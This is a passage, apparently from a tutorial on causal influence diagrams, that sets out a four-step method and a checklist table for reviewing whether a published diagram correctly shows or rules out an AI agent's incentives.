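In the 1980s, a British company paid consultants to advise on building a new factory. They interviewed staff, went away to build a model and returned with a recommendation. The company later told Phillips that they had not dealt with the underlying problem. Phillips then built a model with the company's own people, who chose to refurbish an existing factory. Readers of a published CID are in the position of that company when the consultants returned, since they receive a finished model of a problem that may not be theirs. They can review it in four steps:

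1. Name the owner and the choice, and write down which findings would change it.
2. Work backwards from the verdict. If the diagram rules out an incentive, start with the missing arrows and the parts that adapt, because a mistake there could restore the incentive. If it admits one, start with the numbers and the training algorithm, because the incentive may be absent or too weak to affect behaviour.
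3. Go through the questions below with someone who knows how the developers trained the system and someone who would prefer the opposite verdict.
4. Revise the diagram whenever an answer changes the verdict, and repeat the questions that the revision affects. Stop when the remaining disagreements would not change the owner's choice and nobody has a new objection.

| Modelling choice | Question to ask | Sign that it has gone wrong |
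|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What would the owner do differently if the verdict changed? | The owner is using the verdict for a choice that the modeller did not consider |
| Variables | Could two people measure and change each variable in the same way? | The verdict changes when a reviewer adds a plausible variable or imagines another way of changing an existing one |
| Decisions and utilities | Which parts would behave differently if their effects changed and the developers retrained the system? | A chance node adapts, as the actor does in an actor-critic system |
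| Missing arrows | What evidence supports each omission that the verdict needs? | A reviewer can describe a realistic route for the influence, such as a leaked answer |
| Information links | Could any input reveal something that the agent supposedly cannot see? | The system's choices vary with a hidden variable even when its listed observations stay the same |
| Objective over time | Which reward function scores a later outcome, and how does the agent predict its own later actions? | The diagram uses the current reward function, but the program only sends the agent a reward after each step |
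| Adaptation | What data did the developers use for each learned part, and when will they retrain it? | A mechanism that is not a decision rule depends on another mechanism |
| Predictors and copies | When and how does the predictor get its information, and does a copy's choice change with the agent's? | The verdict depends on whether the predictor runs the agent's code or stores an answer, and the modeller has not said which |
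| Numbers | How strong would a disputed influence have to be to change the best policy? | The plausible range includes that strength |
| Trained system | Does the training algorithm favour the policy that is best in the diagram? | Developers remove the path that creates the incentive and retrain, but the behaviour stays the same |

The last sign needs care because, if the behaviour stays the same, the incentive may not have been its cause, or retraining may have failed to find the new best policy. A reviewer can tell these apart by checking whether the retrained system would score higher by behaving differently.

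A review also goes out of date. If developers keep retraining a product on data from its users, as with the social chatbot described earlier, the owner should repeat the questions about adaptation and numbers each time.
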